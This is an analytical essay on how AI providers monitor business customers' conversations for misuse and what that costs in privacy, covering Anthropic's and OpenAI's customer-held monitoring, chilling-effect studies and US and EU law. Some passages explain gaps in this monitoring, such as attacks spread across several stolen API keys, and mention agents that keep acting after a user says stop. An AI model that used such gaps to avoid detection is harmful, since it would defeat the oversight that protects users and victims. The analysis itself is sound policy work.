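OpenAI did not copy Anthropic's rule. On 19 August it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing and promised to keep offering zero data retention. The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning to let businesses hold the required data themselves (*Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic announced that system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It began rolling the system out on 23 November, according to *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026).

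Within two weeks, both companies had announced similar designs for customer-held monitoring, in which the provider's software looks for misuse but the customer controls the data's storage or encryption keys. Chen and Jiang's model of insurers had suggested that a market might instead split between a company that monitors closely and one that doesn't. OpenAI's offer probably put pressure on Anthropic, but Anthropic was already working with customers on a change, so OpenAI may not have caused it.

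Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works as follows, according to Anthropic's announcement and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*:

1. A customer sends a prompt to Claude, and classifiers check the individual request as they did before.
2. The prompt and output go into the customer's own cloud account, where they stay for 30 days. Once the transfer is complete, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.
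3. The customer encrypts the data with its own keys, decides which of its staff can open it and keeps a record of who does.
4. Automated systems read the stored conversations together. They look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of stolen log-ins, and AI agents doing things their users did not intend, such as breaking into a database.
5. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it writes a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the report from its storage or through an API.
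6. The customer's own staff look up the conversations and decide what to do.

Customers can choose which of the main controls they want. For example, a business might keep the data in its own account without managing its own encryption keys. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage. When a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring, so the data never leaves its systems.

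*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that the provider's software must still unlock and read text to scan it, wherever the text is, even if the customer holds the encryption keys. A promise that employees can't see the text is therefore weaker than a promise that nobody's systems can. The article appeared before Anthropic's system was available, and neither company had then published an independent audit of its design. Customers do get some control. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, they can check how their key has been used and withdraw Anthropic's access to it. But withdrawing access would presumably also stop the monitoring, and Anthropic might then refuse to provide Fable.

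### Who sees an alert at OpenAI

Private Safety Processing also scans related conversations together. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. The system also looks for AI agents that carry on after a user tells them to stop. Its main version keeps the text in the customer's storage.

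The main difference is that OpenAI sends the full alert to the customer and receives only a short signal itself, giving the type of activity and its severity. It can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff can't open the conversations, even flagged ones, unless the customer shares them to appeal or help with an investigation. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.

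OpenAI's current documentation makes zero data retention seem less guaranteed than the August announcement did. The company can withdraw it from a particular customer for a particular model by giving written notice. OpenAI then uses a mode called Private Retention, in which it keeps the text encrypted on its own servers and no person reviews it unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead impose Safety Retention, which allows staff to read conversations that its classifiers have flagged. OpenAI promised a technical white paper on the system for September, and the documentation refers readers to an appendix of that paper for more about Private Retention.

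| Arrangement | Where the text is after the reply | Who can read flagged text | Who gets the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero data retention | Deleted, with a few exceptions | Nobody, with the same exceptions | The provider |
| Anthropic's June rule | Anthropic's or a cloud company's systems | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all controls on | The customer's cloud account | The customer's staff | The customer |
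| Private Safety Processing, in the customer's storage | Storage the customer controls | The customer's staff | The customer, with a short signal to OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI keeps flagged text | OpenAI's reviewers | OpenAI |

While they wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, eligible customers can use Fable in their own internal applications without anyone having to store the data (zero data retention). Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company can withdraw this option, including in response to misuse. The default is still 30 days' storage, even for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to the list of covered models in November. CX Today's headline that Anthropic had dropped the requirement was therefore wrong for most customers. Customers who move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards must still keep data that Anthropic's software can monitor, as The Stack notes.

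### What providers give up

Customer-held monitoring's biggest weakness is that the customer has to investigate itself. This should work well if somebody has stolen the customer's key, because the customer wants the thief out. It should work reasonably well for a rogue employee. It works badly if managers are involved in the fraud, or if an employee's hacking benefits the company. In its announcement, Anthropic said flags would go straight to the customer, but did not explain what it would do if the customer ignored one.

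OpenAI is better protected against a dishonest customer because it gets its own signal and can close the account, but it has to judge without reading the conversations. In the earlier invented example, 810 harmful and 500 innocent conversations were still flagged before a person read them. A provider that acted on every flag would be wrong 38 percent of the time. It could wait for the customer's explanation, but a dishonest customer could give a false one and choose which conversations to share.

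Investigating also takes staff. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that zero data retention shifts the work of investigating to the customer rather than removing it. A large bank already has a team that handles security alerts around the clock. A small software company might have one overworked engineer, who could easily leave a Safety Case unread over a weekend. Attackers as fast as the suspected ShinyHunters criminals described earlier would have finished long before the engineer read it.

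Misuse that involves several customers may also be harder to detect. The French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties used API keys stolen from different businesses. If the software examines each business's storage separately, each will hold only part of the attack, which might be too little to trigger an alert. OpenAI could notice similar signals from several customers, though a category and a severity level give it little to match. Anthropic could do the same only if it receives comparable signals. Detection would be easier if the provider held all the data itself, which is an advantage of the June rule.

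Customer-held monitoring could also leave victims outside the company unwarned. After the espionage campaign of 2025, Anthropic used its records to work out which organisations to warn. Under customer-held monitoring, those records would belong to the business whose account the attackers had used. That business might warn the victims, or its lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible. Providers could reduce this problem by contractually requiring customers to investigate serious alerts within a day or two and report confirmed attacks on others.

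Providers will also find it harder to improve their software. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use the stored data to train classifiers, and its staff can't read the conversations to see which flags were wrong. Customers could tell Anthropic whether each Safety Case was justified, without sending any text. But they know only about cases the software raised, so Anthropic wouldn't learn from them about the misuse it missed.

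Customers who previously had zero data retention now have records that could be stolen. Someone who breaks into a law firm's cloud account may find a month of its lawyers' questions to Claude, which nobody would have kept before June. Popular AI distinguishes between where a compulsory copy is stored and whether one exists at all. The firm can protect its copy with keys and access rules, but these don't eliminate the risk created by keeping it.

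Despite all this, I would expect customer-held monitoring to be a good bargain for large, reputable businesses.

Their most likely misusers are thieves and rogue employees, whom they want to catch anyway. The case is much weaker for a new company with a few staff and thousands of outside users, because the provider has little reason to assume that anyone there will act on an alert.

### Whether the rule drove away the safest customers

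In Jin and Vasserman's data, safer drivers minded tracking less, so those who accepted it were safer on average than those who refused. The storage rule seems to have had the opposite effect. Some of the strongest objections came from banks, law firms and health companies, which had lawful secrets to protect. If they stayed away while everyone else accepted the rule, the remaining customers would be riskier on average.

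This reversal is plausible, but a small difference in which accounts leave would cancel it. Suppose 2,000 organisations have zero data retention. Half are banks, hospitals and law firms, with five misused accounts among them. The other half are ordinary companies, with 15 misused accounts. The overall rate of misuse is 1 percent. After the rule, 400 of the regulated firms and 200 of the others leave, and the misused accounts leave in proportion, two from the first group and three from the second. That leaves 15 misused accounts out of 1,400, or 1.07 percent. If one more misused account had left in place of a lawful one, the rate would have stayed at 1 percent, and if two more had, it would have fallen.

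Public statements can't show which of these happened, because a bank that objects to storage has its lawyers write to Anthropic, while a fraudster who objects leaves without complaining. The rule's known supporters, Databricks and Stripe, are as respectable as its known opponents, so there is little sign that a company's attitude to storage indicates how risky it is.

A business's refusal to accept storage may reveal very little about its risk of misuse. A driver who refuses tracking is deciding about their own driving, but in a business, lawyers and security staff make the decision about storage, and the misuser is usually someone else, such as an employee in another department or a thief in another country. A thief with a stolen key doesn't choose the victim's storage settings, though one with several keys might prefer an account that stores nothing. For these kinds of misuse, the selection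 effect is probably weak in either direction. It should be stronger among small companies whose owners use the model themselves.

Anthropic had to change who held the data, because a discount doesn't release a law firm from its duty of confidentiality. Money might have solved the problem more easily for drivers, since an insurer can offer a bigger discount to those who dislike tracking.

Anthropic decides who is eligible for the temporary exemption, which creates another kind of selection. If it exempts the businesses it trusts most, they should have less misuse than other customers, but Anthropic will also detect less of whatever misuse they have. Comparing the two groups would make storage look useless or even harmful. Anthropic could get a fairer comparison by moving eligible businesses to the new system in random order and counting confirmed cases of stolen keys, which many businesses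 would eventually discover without Anthropic's help.

Consumers have none of these options. Private Safety Processing is for businesses and API customers, and Axios notes that OpenAI's zero data retention controls don't cover even people who pay for ChatGPT Plus or Pro. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom may want privacy as much as a bank does, but has no legal department to negotiate for it. They can accept the storage, use another model or not ask the question.

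## Surveys and experiments on self-censorship under monitoring

People sometimes give up lawful speech or inquiry because they think they are being watched. Researchers call this a chilling effect, and it is hard to measure because unasked questions leave no record. Some of the best evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, exposed a surveillance programme called PRISM. The leaked documents listed Google, Microsoft and other internet companies as sources of users' data. Google had been on the list since January 2009, so the main change in June 2013 was in public knowledge. Researchers could therefore compare people's behaviour before and after they learned about the monitoring.

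### Wikipedia articles about terrorism

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and al-Qaeda between January 2012 and August 2014. The subjects came from a list of terrorism-related words that the US Department of Homeland Security looks for on social media. Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after. The gap between the lines shows the immediate effect, and a change in slope suggests a lasting one.

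Views fell by about 30 percent in June 2013. But the article on Hamas distorted the trends before and after June, because its readership soared during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the fall was just under 25 percent. Monthly views grew by about 41,000 each month before June and shrank by about 26,000 each month afterwards. English Wikipedia overall also lost around 15 percent of its views in June, so the revelations could explain the remaining 10 percentage points or so, which is nearly 300,000 views a month.

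Penney also compared views of the 30 most sensitive articles, which fell by 26 percent, with views of articles on less sensitive subjects. Views of articles about infrastructure, such as bridges, fell by only 2 percent. The gap was smaller for articles about security agencies, whose views fell by about 19 percent after Penney removed two articles with erratic traffic. Penney describes that drop in the text as statistically insignificant, but its p-value in the results table is 0.010, which most researchers would call significant. Correcting for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the previous month's reduced the drop to 7 percent, while views of the terrorism articles still fell by 25 percent.

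There was no true control group because everyone was exposed to the news. Page counts also don't measure whether readers found the same information elsewhere. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, in which case some of the fall was a return to normal. The data cover 14 months after June 2013, and a gradual loss of interest in terrorism would look much like a lasting chilling effect.

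### Google searches

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tracked weekly searches for 282 terms in the US and ten of its trading partners in 2013. Nearly 6,000 people each rated one term for how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government, a friend and others. After Edward Snowden's surveillance revelations that June, searches fell by roughly 10 percent for terms rated above average for risk of trouble with the government. The fall in the US mainly affected those terms, while people in the other countries also searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with a friend.

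The fall in the US appeared within five weeks. Marthews and Tucker found no such change in June 2012, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. Controlling for the amount of news coverage did not change the result. Their data stop at the end of 2013.

The size of the effect is less certain. Penney says the same study found a fall of 5 percent. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration" of a small change. Google publishes only an index of each term's popularity, so nobody can convert the fall into a number of lost searches. The average term scored only 1.55 out of 5 for trouble with the government, so the "above-average" group must include many words that hardly anyone would be afraid to type. Embarrassing searches also fell outside the US, so something other than PRISM may have been reducing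 sensitive searches of all kinds.

### How quickly interest in privacy faded

The main evidence against a large reaction is *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, which followed American web users from May 2013 to January 2014, mostly using data from Microsoft. The share of Bing users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the week after Snowden's revelations. By comparison, the share searching for the royal baby rose by 1.5 percentage points on the day Prince George was born. Visits to web pages about privacy rose by 4 percent for a week, then fell below their original level. Use of Tor, which hides people's location and browsing, rose by up to 10 percent, but only for about three weeks.

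Self-reports suggest a bigger change. In a Pew Research Center survey (2015), 22 percent of US adults said they had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat" since the disclosures. In a 2013 survey by PEN, a writers' organisation that campaigns for free expression, 28 percent of the members who responded said they had censored themselves. Both figures depend on people accurately remembering and describing their own behaviour, and the writers most worried about surveillance may have been the most likely to reply to PEN.

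These findings may be compatible, because avoiding an article about dirty bombs takes less effort than installing Tor. A person could also stop reading about terrorism without ever searching for "privacy". Overall, the 2013 evidence points to a modest chilling effect on a narrow set of subjects, but it is much less clear whether the effect lasted.

### What chatbot users believe

Chatbot users seem to regard their conversations as private but know little about what happens to their data. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey in which 82 percent of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive. Whether respondents found it acceptable to pass the data on depended mainly on the conditions, such as consent.

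Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) describes a poll of AI users by DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy. One in three said they had told a chatbot secrets that they had kept from people they trusted. Among those polled, 53 percent did not know or were unsure whether AI tools train on their chats, and 75 percent did not know or were unsure that the police can subpoena those chats. It is believable that so many users are unaware of the police's power to do this, but DuckDuckGo benefits if people worry about privacy, so it had a reason to ask questions that would produce alarming answers.

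If most people don't know that others can obtain their chats, their present behaviour is weak evidence of how they would react if they did. Google's users also searched freely for years while the company was on the PRISM list. Chilling effects from AI monitoring could grow suddenly after a well-publicised case, even if providers changed nothing.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI. They found steady growth in concern about the privacy and security of AI agents. Most of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI models. Reddit's users are also younger, more male and more educated than the public, and people who post complaints may not change how they use the product.

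### Health, law and other sensitive subjects

*PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study by Liu and colleagues that asked 846 adults in China about mental-health information that comes up in a medical consultation with a chatbot. The participants were very concerned about privacy, yet many disclosed personal details, partly for convenience and partly because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that the chatbot would keep the information confidential.

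*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that the women studied generally felt comfortable asking chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, although they often thought chatbots riskier for their privacy than search engines, period-tracking apps or doctors. But most had significant concerns about asking about abortion, particularly if they lived in states that restrict it. Providers do scan conversations for breaches of their own rules, so the researchers' finding of no evidence that popular chatbots carry out proactive surveillance is too reassuring as a general statement. The women's more realistic fear was that the police could demand a record the company had kept.

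People with legal problems have a similar reason to be careful. According to Tech Times UK, The Washington Post found a dozen recent court cases over two years in which chatbot conversations appeared in public records. In many of them, investigators had taken the conversations from the user's own device, so deleting the company's copy would not have helped. A dozen is very few compared with the number of chatbot users, but someone facing a divorce or a criminal charge might reasonably withhold details from a chatbot.

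### Experiments on what people tell chatbots

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested the effect of a chatbot's promise to forget what users tell it. They recruited 127 Americans to talk to a chatbot on two days, once about loneliness and relationships and once about hobbies. For half, the chatbot introduced itself as a stranger that would not remember the conversation. For the rest, it introduced itself as a companion that would remember, and on the second day the screen showed what they had written on the first.

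People felt more comfortable discussing loneliness with the forgetful chatbot (5.98 versus 5.53 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was clear only among those who discussed loneliness on the first day. There was no significant difference when people discussed hobbies.

The effect on what people wrote was less clear. Their answers about loneliness averaged 86 words with the forgetful chatbot and 73 with the companion, a gap that could be due to chance. But with so few participants, the experiment can't rule out that the promise to remember shortened answers by nearly 30 words, or about a third. Word counts also don't capture subtler self-censorship. One person with the companion kept some answers vague, and another left out names and identifying details. AI users who do this still get an answer, but it may be less useful.

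This is only a rough guide to monitoring, because the participants learned what the chatbot would remember but not whether a company would scan or read their words. The two chatbots also had different personalities. Cox and colleagues logged everyone's replies, even when the chatbot had said it would forget them, but didn't read them.

A chatbot's manner may affect what people disclose more than any monitoring notice does. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, made by combining three AI models with four sets of instructions. As the title indicates, malicious chatbots can get people to reveal personal information. A sympathetic chatbot might similarly offset much of the caution that a monitoring notice produces.

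The trial of monitoring notices proposed earlier could measure the chilling effect directly by comparing how many people in each group ask lawful questions about health, law or mental distress. If 5 percent of users normally ask a health question in a given month, a provider with about 28,000 users in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 4.5 percent. Misuse is much rarer, so detecting a change in it would take far more users. The provider could therefore learn how much its notices discourage lawful questions well before it learned whether they deter misuse. It should count users who leave as not having asked, because excluding them would leave out the people who minded the notices most.

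### Why stated dislike and conduct differ

People can complain about monitoring in a survey without giving anything up, but if they stop using a chatbot, they lose its help. That help is immediate, while the harm from an exposed conversation is uncertain and may be years away. Some people, like those in the Chinese health study, share information because they are mistaken about who can see it. Others, such as people who can't afford a therapist, have no good alternative.

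People's behavior is better evidence than their survey answers of how many questions monitoring prevents, but it misses part of the cost. Suppose 120 people each have a lawful question and would each pay $4 to stop a company from storing it. The answer is worth $10 to 100 of them, so they ask anyway and are each $4 worse off than they would be without monitoring. It is worth only $3 to the other 20, so they don't ask and each lose that $3. The total loss is $460, but a researcher who counted questions would detect only the 20 missing ones, which account for $60 of the loss.

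Surveys can detect the discomfort of the 100 people who asked, but they are bad at pricing it. Jin and Vasserman's estimate that tracking bothered drivers by an average of $93 is more useful because it is based on discounts that drivers actually turned down. An AI provider could produce a comparable estimate by offering randomly chosen customers different discounts for accepting longer storage. That estimate would still be too low if customers didn't understand what storage involved, and the DuckDuckGo poll suggests many don't.

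### Monitoring by companies and by governments

Monitoring by a company should be less frightening than monitoring by a government, because a government can prosecute people, while a company can usually do little more than close their accounts. The 2013 evidence offers some support for this. Americans cut back on searches that might get them into trouble with the government, but not on those that might get them into trouble with a friend. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* notes that Facebook reported a loss of trust after the disclosures but no change in how often people used it.

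In DuckDuckGo's poll, about 40 percent of respondents completely distrusted technology companies with their data, not much less than the nearly half who had no faith in the federal authorities. A proper test of whether self-censorship depends on who is monitoring would tell one random group that a company monitors a service and another that a government does, then compare what they ask.

The difference also shrinks when a company's records can reach the police. PRISM was a way for the US government to obtain data that companies held. Monitoring by OpenAI or Anthropic is probably much less chilling than the 2013 surveillance revelations for somebody who wants help with a cover letter, but the two may feel almost the same to a woman asking about abortion in a state that bans it.

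### Scanning by software and reading by people

The best evidence that people mind being read by humans more than being scanned by software comes from businesses. Several companies welcomed customer-held monitoring, which keeps the scanning but gives the provider's staff no access. Businesses have duties of confidentiality that most individuals don't, so consumers may not share their preferences.

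People also seem to care what happens after the scan. In the Chinese health study, participants found disclosure much less acceptable when the recipient would store the information or pass it on. By that standard, a classifier that checks a message and keeps nothing should bother people less than one that saves the message for a reviewer. But users can't see whether a particular message is saved. Someone who knows that staff read a few flagged conversations may hold back in every conversation, particularly when the subject is self-harm or drugs and a false positive seems likely.

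### Support for monitoring as protection

Many people approve of monitoring that they think keeps them safe. In July 2013, weeks after the first disclosures about the US government's surveillance programmes, 50 percent of Americans approved of the programmes and 44 percent disapproved, according to a Pew survey cited by Marthews and Tucker. Databricks and Stripe, both business customers of Anthropic, supported its original storage rule. If most users see monitoring as protection against fraudsters and stalkers, it might make them more willing to use a chatbot.

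That support can fade as people learn more. By January 2014, disapproval of the US programmes had risen to 53 percent. People who approve of monitoring in general can still censor themselves because they don't want anyone to mistake them for a criminal. Penney asked 415 people to rate the terrorism-related topics on a five-point scale. On average, they rated the likelihood that reading about a topic would get them into trouble with the government at 1.95, and the likelihood that they would avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring at 2.62. Both averages are below the midpoint, so respondents were mildly reluctant rather than afraid.

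Majority approval is also a poor measure of the harm from monitoring, because that harm falls unevenly. If 95 of 100 users are happy with monitoring and the other five stop asking about an abortion, an abusive partner or thoughts of suicide, a poll would show overwhelming support, even though those five may have needed answers most.

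## Legal limits on monitoring, and reports of users to police

Monitoring can harm lawful users if a company later uses the records for a purpose other than the one it stated. This has happened to drivers, and American regulators spent much of 2025 and 2026 dealing with it.

### Driving data that reached insurers

General Motors (GM) promoted its Smart Driver programme as a way to become a safer driver, and enrolled millions of people between 2016 and 2024. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), GM sold drivers' names, locations and driving records to two data brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis, which planned to rate drivers for insurers. GM had stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell such data. It made about $20 million from the sales nationwide.

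GM has since agreed to pay more than 11 times that amount. It settled with California for $12.75 million in May 2026, and with 35 states and the District of Columbia for $220 million in October (Stempel, 2026, *GM to Pay $220M to Settle Privacy Claims*). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised a separate order in January 2026 that bars GM for five years from giving drivers' location and behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with a few exceptions such as sending a location to the emergency services.

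Selling the data could hardly have made anyone drive better, because drivers who don't know an insurer will see their braking have no reason to brake more gently. Insurers could only use the data to sort drivers, and the FTC alleged that they used it to set prices and deny coverage, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GM and OnStar*. California bans insurers from pricing on driving data, so the sales probably didn't raise anyone's premium there. The state still took action, because its privacy law limits how long companies can keep personal data and what they can do with it. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said companies can't just "hold on to data and use it later for another purpose".

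Texas made similar allegations against the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity in January 2025. The state claims that the companies paid app developers millions of dollars to include tracking software in their apps and built a database on more than 45 million Americans, according to National Law Review's *MASSIVE WIN FOR PLAINTIFFS* (2026). So far the dispute has mostly been about whether Texas can sue in its own courts. In April 2025 a judge ruled that it couldn't sue the parent company or one of the Arity companies there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). Texas appealed, and the appeals judges seemed divided at a hearing in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026).

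A separate lawsuit by drivers has got further. In March 2026 a federal judge in Chicago, Jeremy Daniel, allowed their claims of wiretapping, inaccurate credit reporting and invasion of privacy to proceed. Judges must treat the allegations as true at this stage, so the ruling doesn't establish that Allstate did anything wrong. *In re ALLSTATE and ARITY consumer privacy litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois) quotes what two of the apps told their users. Fuel Rewards said it would use their location to find cheap petrol nearby and send them personalised offers. Life360 mentioned research, advertising and analytics. Neither passage mentions insurance. The software also couldn't detect who was driving, so it allegedly recorded trips by bus, taxi and roller coaster as the phone owner's own driving.

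An AI provider could misuse its monitoring records in much the same way. It might store conversations to catch fraud and later use them to choose advertisements. It might also sell risk scores, like the abuse scores that Microsoft shows its business customers, to employers or lenders. A novelist could then have trouble getting a mortgage because a classifier flagged a murder scene.

### European data protection law

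The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this principle a general rule. A company must tell people why it is collecting their data, and it may not later use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. It also needs a legal basis for everything it does with the data. To detect misuse, a provider would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", because fraudsters could refuse consent.

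This basis has a three-part test: the company must have a genuine and lawful interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

Misuse detection easily passes the first part, since the GDPR gives fraud prevention as an example of a legitimate interest. It is harder to say whether a provider needs to store everyone's conversations for 30 days. Suppose it examines 1,000 confirmed cases of misuse and finds that it could have detected 940 with seven days of storage and 990 with 30. The longer period catches 50 more cases, but the provider must store more than four times as much of everyone's text. If those 50 cases were attacks on hospitals, a regulator might well accept the longer period. If they were mostly advertising spam, it probably shouldn't. The provider should also consider whether something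 less intrusive, such as customer-held monitoring, would work as well.

The third part depends on how sensitive the data is, what users expect and how well the provider protects them. Strict limits on which staff can read conversations would help the provider's case, while a vague privacy policy would hurt it.

The rules are stricter for information about health, sex life, religion or political opinions. Besides a legitimate interest, the company needs one of a short list of special justifications, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. People tell chatbots about all these subjects, and a provider can't remove such details from its logs without first scanning the text. It is unclear how strictly courts would apply the rule to details that a provider stores only because users happened to type them.

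When a business customer such as a hospital uses an AI model, the hospital normally decides what happens to its patients' data, and the provider only follows the hospital's instructions. But if the provider keeps the text to look for misuse, it does so for its own purpose and probably needs its own legal basis. This may be one reason regulated businesses objected to Anthropic's storage rule.

The GDPR also lets companies keep personal data only for as long as they need it, but it doesn't set a number of days. Keeping ordinary conversations for thirty days seems fairly easy to defend if the provider has evidence that some attacks take weeks. Anthropic's two years for flagged consumer chats is harder to defend when the flag was wrong, because there is little reason to keep a conversation once a reviewer has cleared it. A provider might want some false positives to improve its classifiers, but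 that is a different purpose, and a small sample would probably be enough.

A company must write an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, which almost certainly includes large-scale scanning of private conversations. The assessment has to explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, what the risks are and how the company will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the regulator before it starts the processing. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, so users rarely see the reasoning.

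The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let people ask for a human review and contest the result. Losing a chatbot account is a nuisance for most people, but it could affect a translator who depends on it seriously enough for the restriction to apply.

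Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 come to about 63,000 a day. If a person spent five minutes on each, the company would need about 650 reviewers working every day, so it presumably made many of those decisions automatically. Adding a reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends might not stop a ban from counting as an automated decision under EU law. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

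Some of these rules may loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The amendments would also make some allowance for sensitive data that ends up in AI systems by accident. The proposal kept the balancing test.

### What American law allows

The US has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so a lot depends on the terms users accept. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies from disclosing the contents of communications they hold for others. They may do so if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Congress wrote the act with services like email in mind, and courts have not settled how far it covers a conversation between a person and a chatbot. De Mello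 Barreto points out that AI providers already have legal ways to tell the authorities about critical threats, but no clear obligation to do so.

The exception requires an emergency but doesn't use the word "imminent," so a provider that reports only imminent threats may be disclosing less than the law allows.

Child sexual abuse material is different because a company must report any it finds, though it has no duty to look for it. Since 2024, companies have also had to keep reported material for a year, to give the police time to ask for it.

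Wiretap laws restrict listening in on a communication while it is happening. The federal law normally allows this if one participant consents, unless the purpose of the interception is to commit some other crime or civil wrong. The claim against Allstate survived because of this exception. Judge Daniel accepted that the apps had consented to the tracking software, but found that the drivers had plausibly alleged that the companies collected the data to break credit-reporting law.

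Several people have brought wiretap claims against AI companies. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, describe three recent cases, none of them about misuse detection. A consumer who messages ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI's own service, so it would be hard to portray OpenAI as an eavesdropper.

A provider could face more legal risk when another business offers the model to its customers. In one of the three cases, a woman called a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound. She argues that SoundHound was more than the restaurant's tool because it used her call to improve its own models. Someone could make the same argument about a provider that scans conversations with a shop's customers for its own safety programme. The provider might reply that preventing abuse is an ordinary part of running its service,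 which the federal law permits. If the shop gave its customers clear notice, the provider would have little need for this defence.

People who object to scanning may also struggle to show that it harmed them. In July 2026 a court dismissed a complaint about Google Gemini's access to private emails and chats because the plaintiffs couldn't identify any personal information it had read or any concrete harm. They have since filed an amended complaint. Users whose conversations are scanned by a misuse classifier will usually have the same difficulty, since nobody tells them what it flagged.

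### When a private search becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not by companies. If a provider scans conversations for its own reasons and then reports a user to the police, courts generally treat the scan as a private search. It can become a government search if officials do enough to encourage it or take part in it.

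Courts have upheld the duty to report child abuse material largely because companies remain free not to search for it. De Mello Barreto quotes a federal appeals court's explanation that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". If a law made AI providers scan for threats, defence lawyers would therefore argue that the provider had searched on the government's behalf without a warrant, and a judge who agreed might exclude the conversation from the trial.

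After a lawful private search, the police may generally look again at what the company has already seen, but they need a warrant to look further. Appeals courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant to open files that only software has examined. In 2020 one court allowed a detective to open images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material, although no Google employee had looked at them. In 2021 another court ruled in a similar case that the police needed a warrant. If judges treat chats the same way, the police will be able to use a conversation that a provider's reviewer has read more easily than one that only a classifier has flagged. This is another reason for a person to check a conversation before the provider refers it to the police.

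A law could instead require providers to keep records. The Supreme Court upheld such a law for banks in 1974. De Mello Barreto explains that the Court relied on three features of that law: the government couldn't get the records without legal process, the law covered particular kinds of transactions, and the records had a clear connection to fighting crime.

Chat records reveal much more than bank transfers do. In 2018 the Court ruled that the police usually need a warrant for records of where a person's phone has been, partly because such records are so revealing and comprehensive, and because phones create them automatically. De Mello Barreto thinks the first two reasons apply strongly to AI conversations. The third applies less, since people choose what to type, but that could change as AI becomes part of ordinary software. A law requiring everyone's chats to be stored for 30 days would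 therefore be harder to defend in court than one covering, say, attempts to get help with biological weapons.

### Court demands for stored chats

Data that a provider stores may later be sought as evidence in court. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) points out that chats generally lack the confidentiality that covers conversations with a lawyer, doctor or therapist. In one case, a teenager sued four social media companies, alleging that their products had harmed his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a conversation in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. Few teenagers would expect the other side's lawyers to read their chats, though a lawyer at the firm representing him said the messages didn't affect the outcome.

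Demands from the authorities are still rare compared with the number of users, but they are increasing. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

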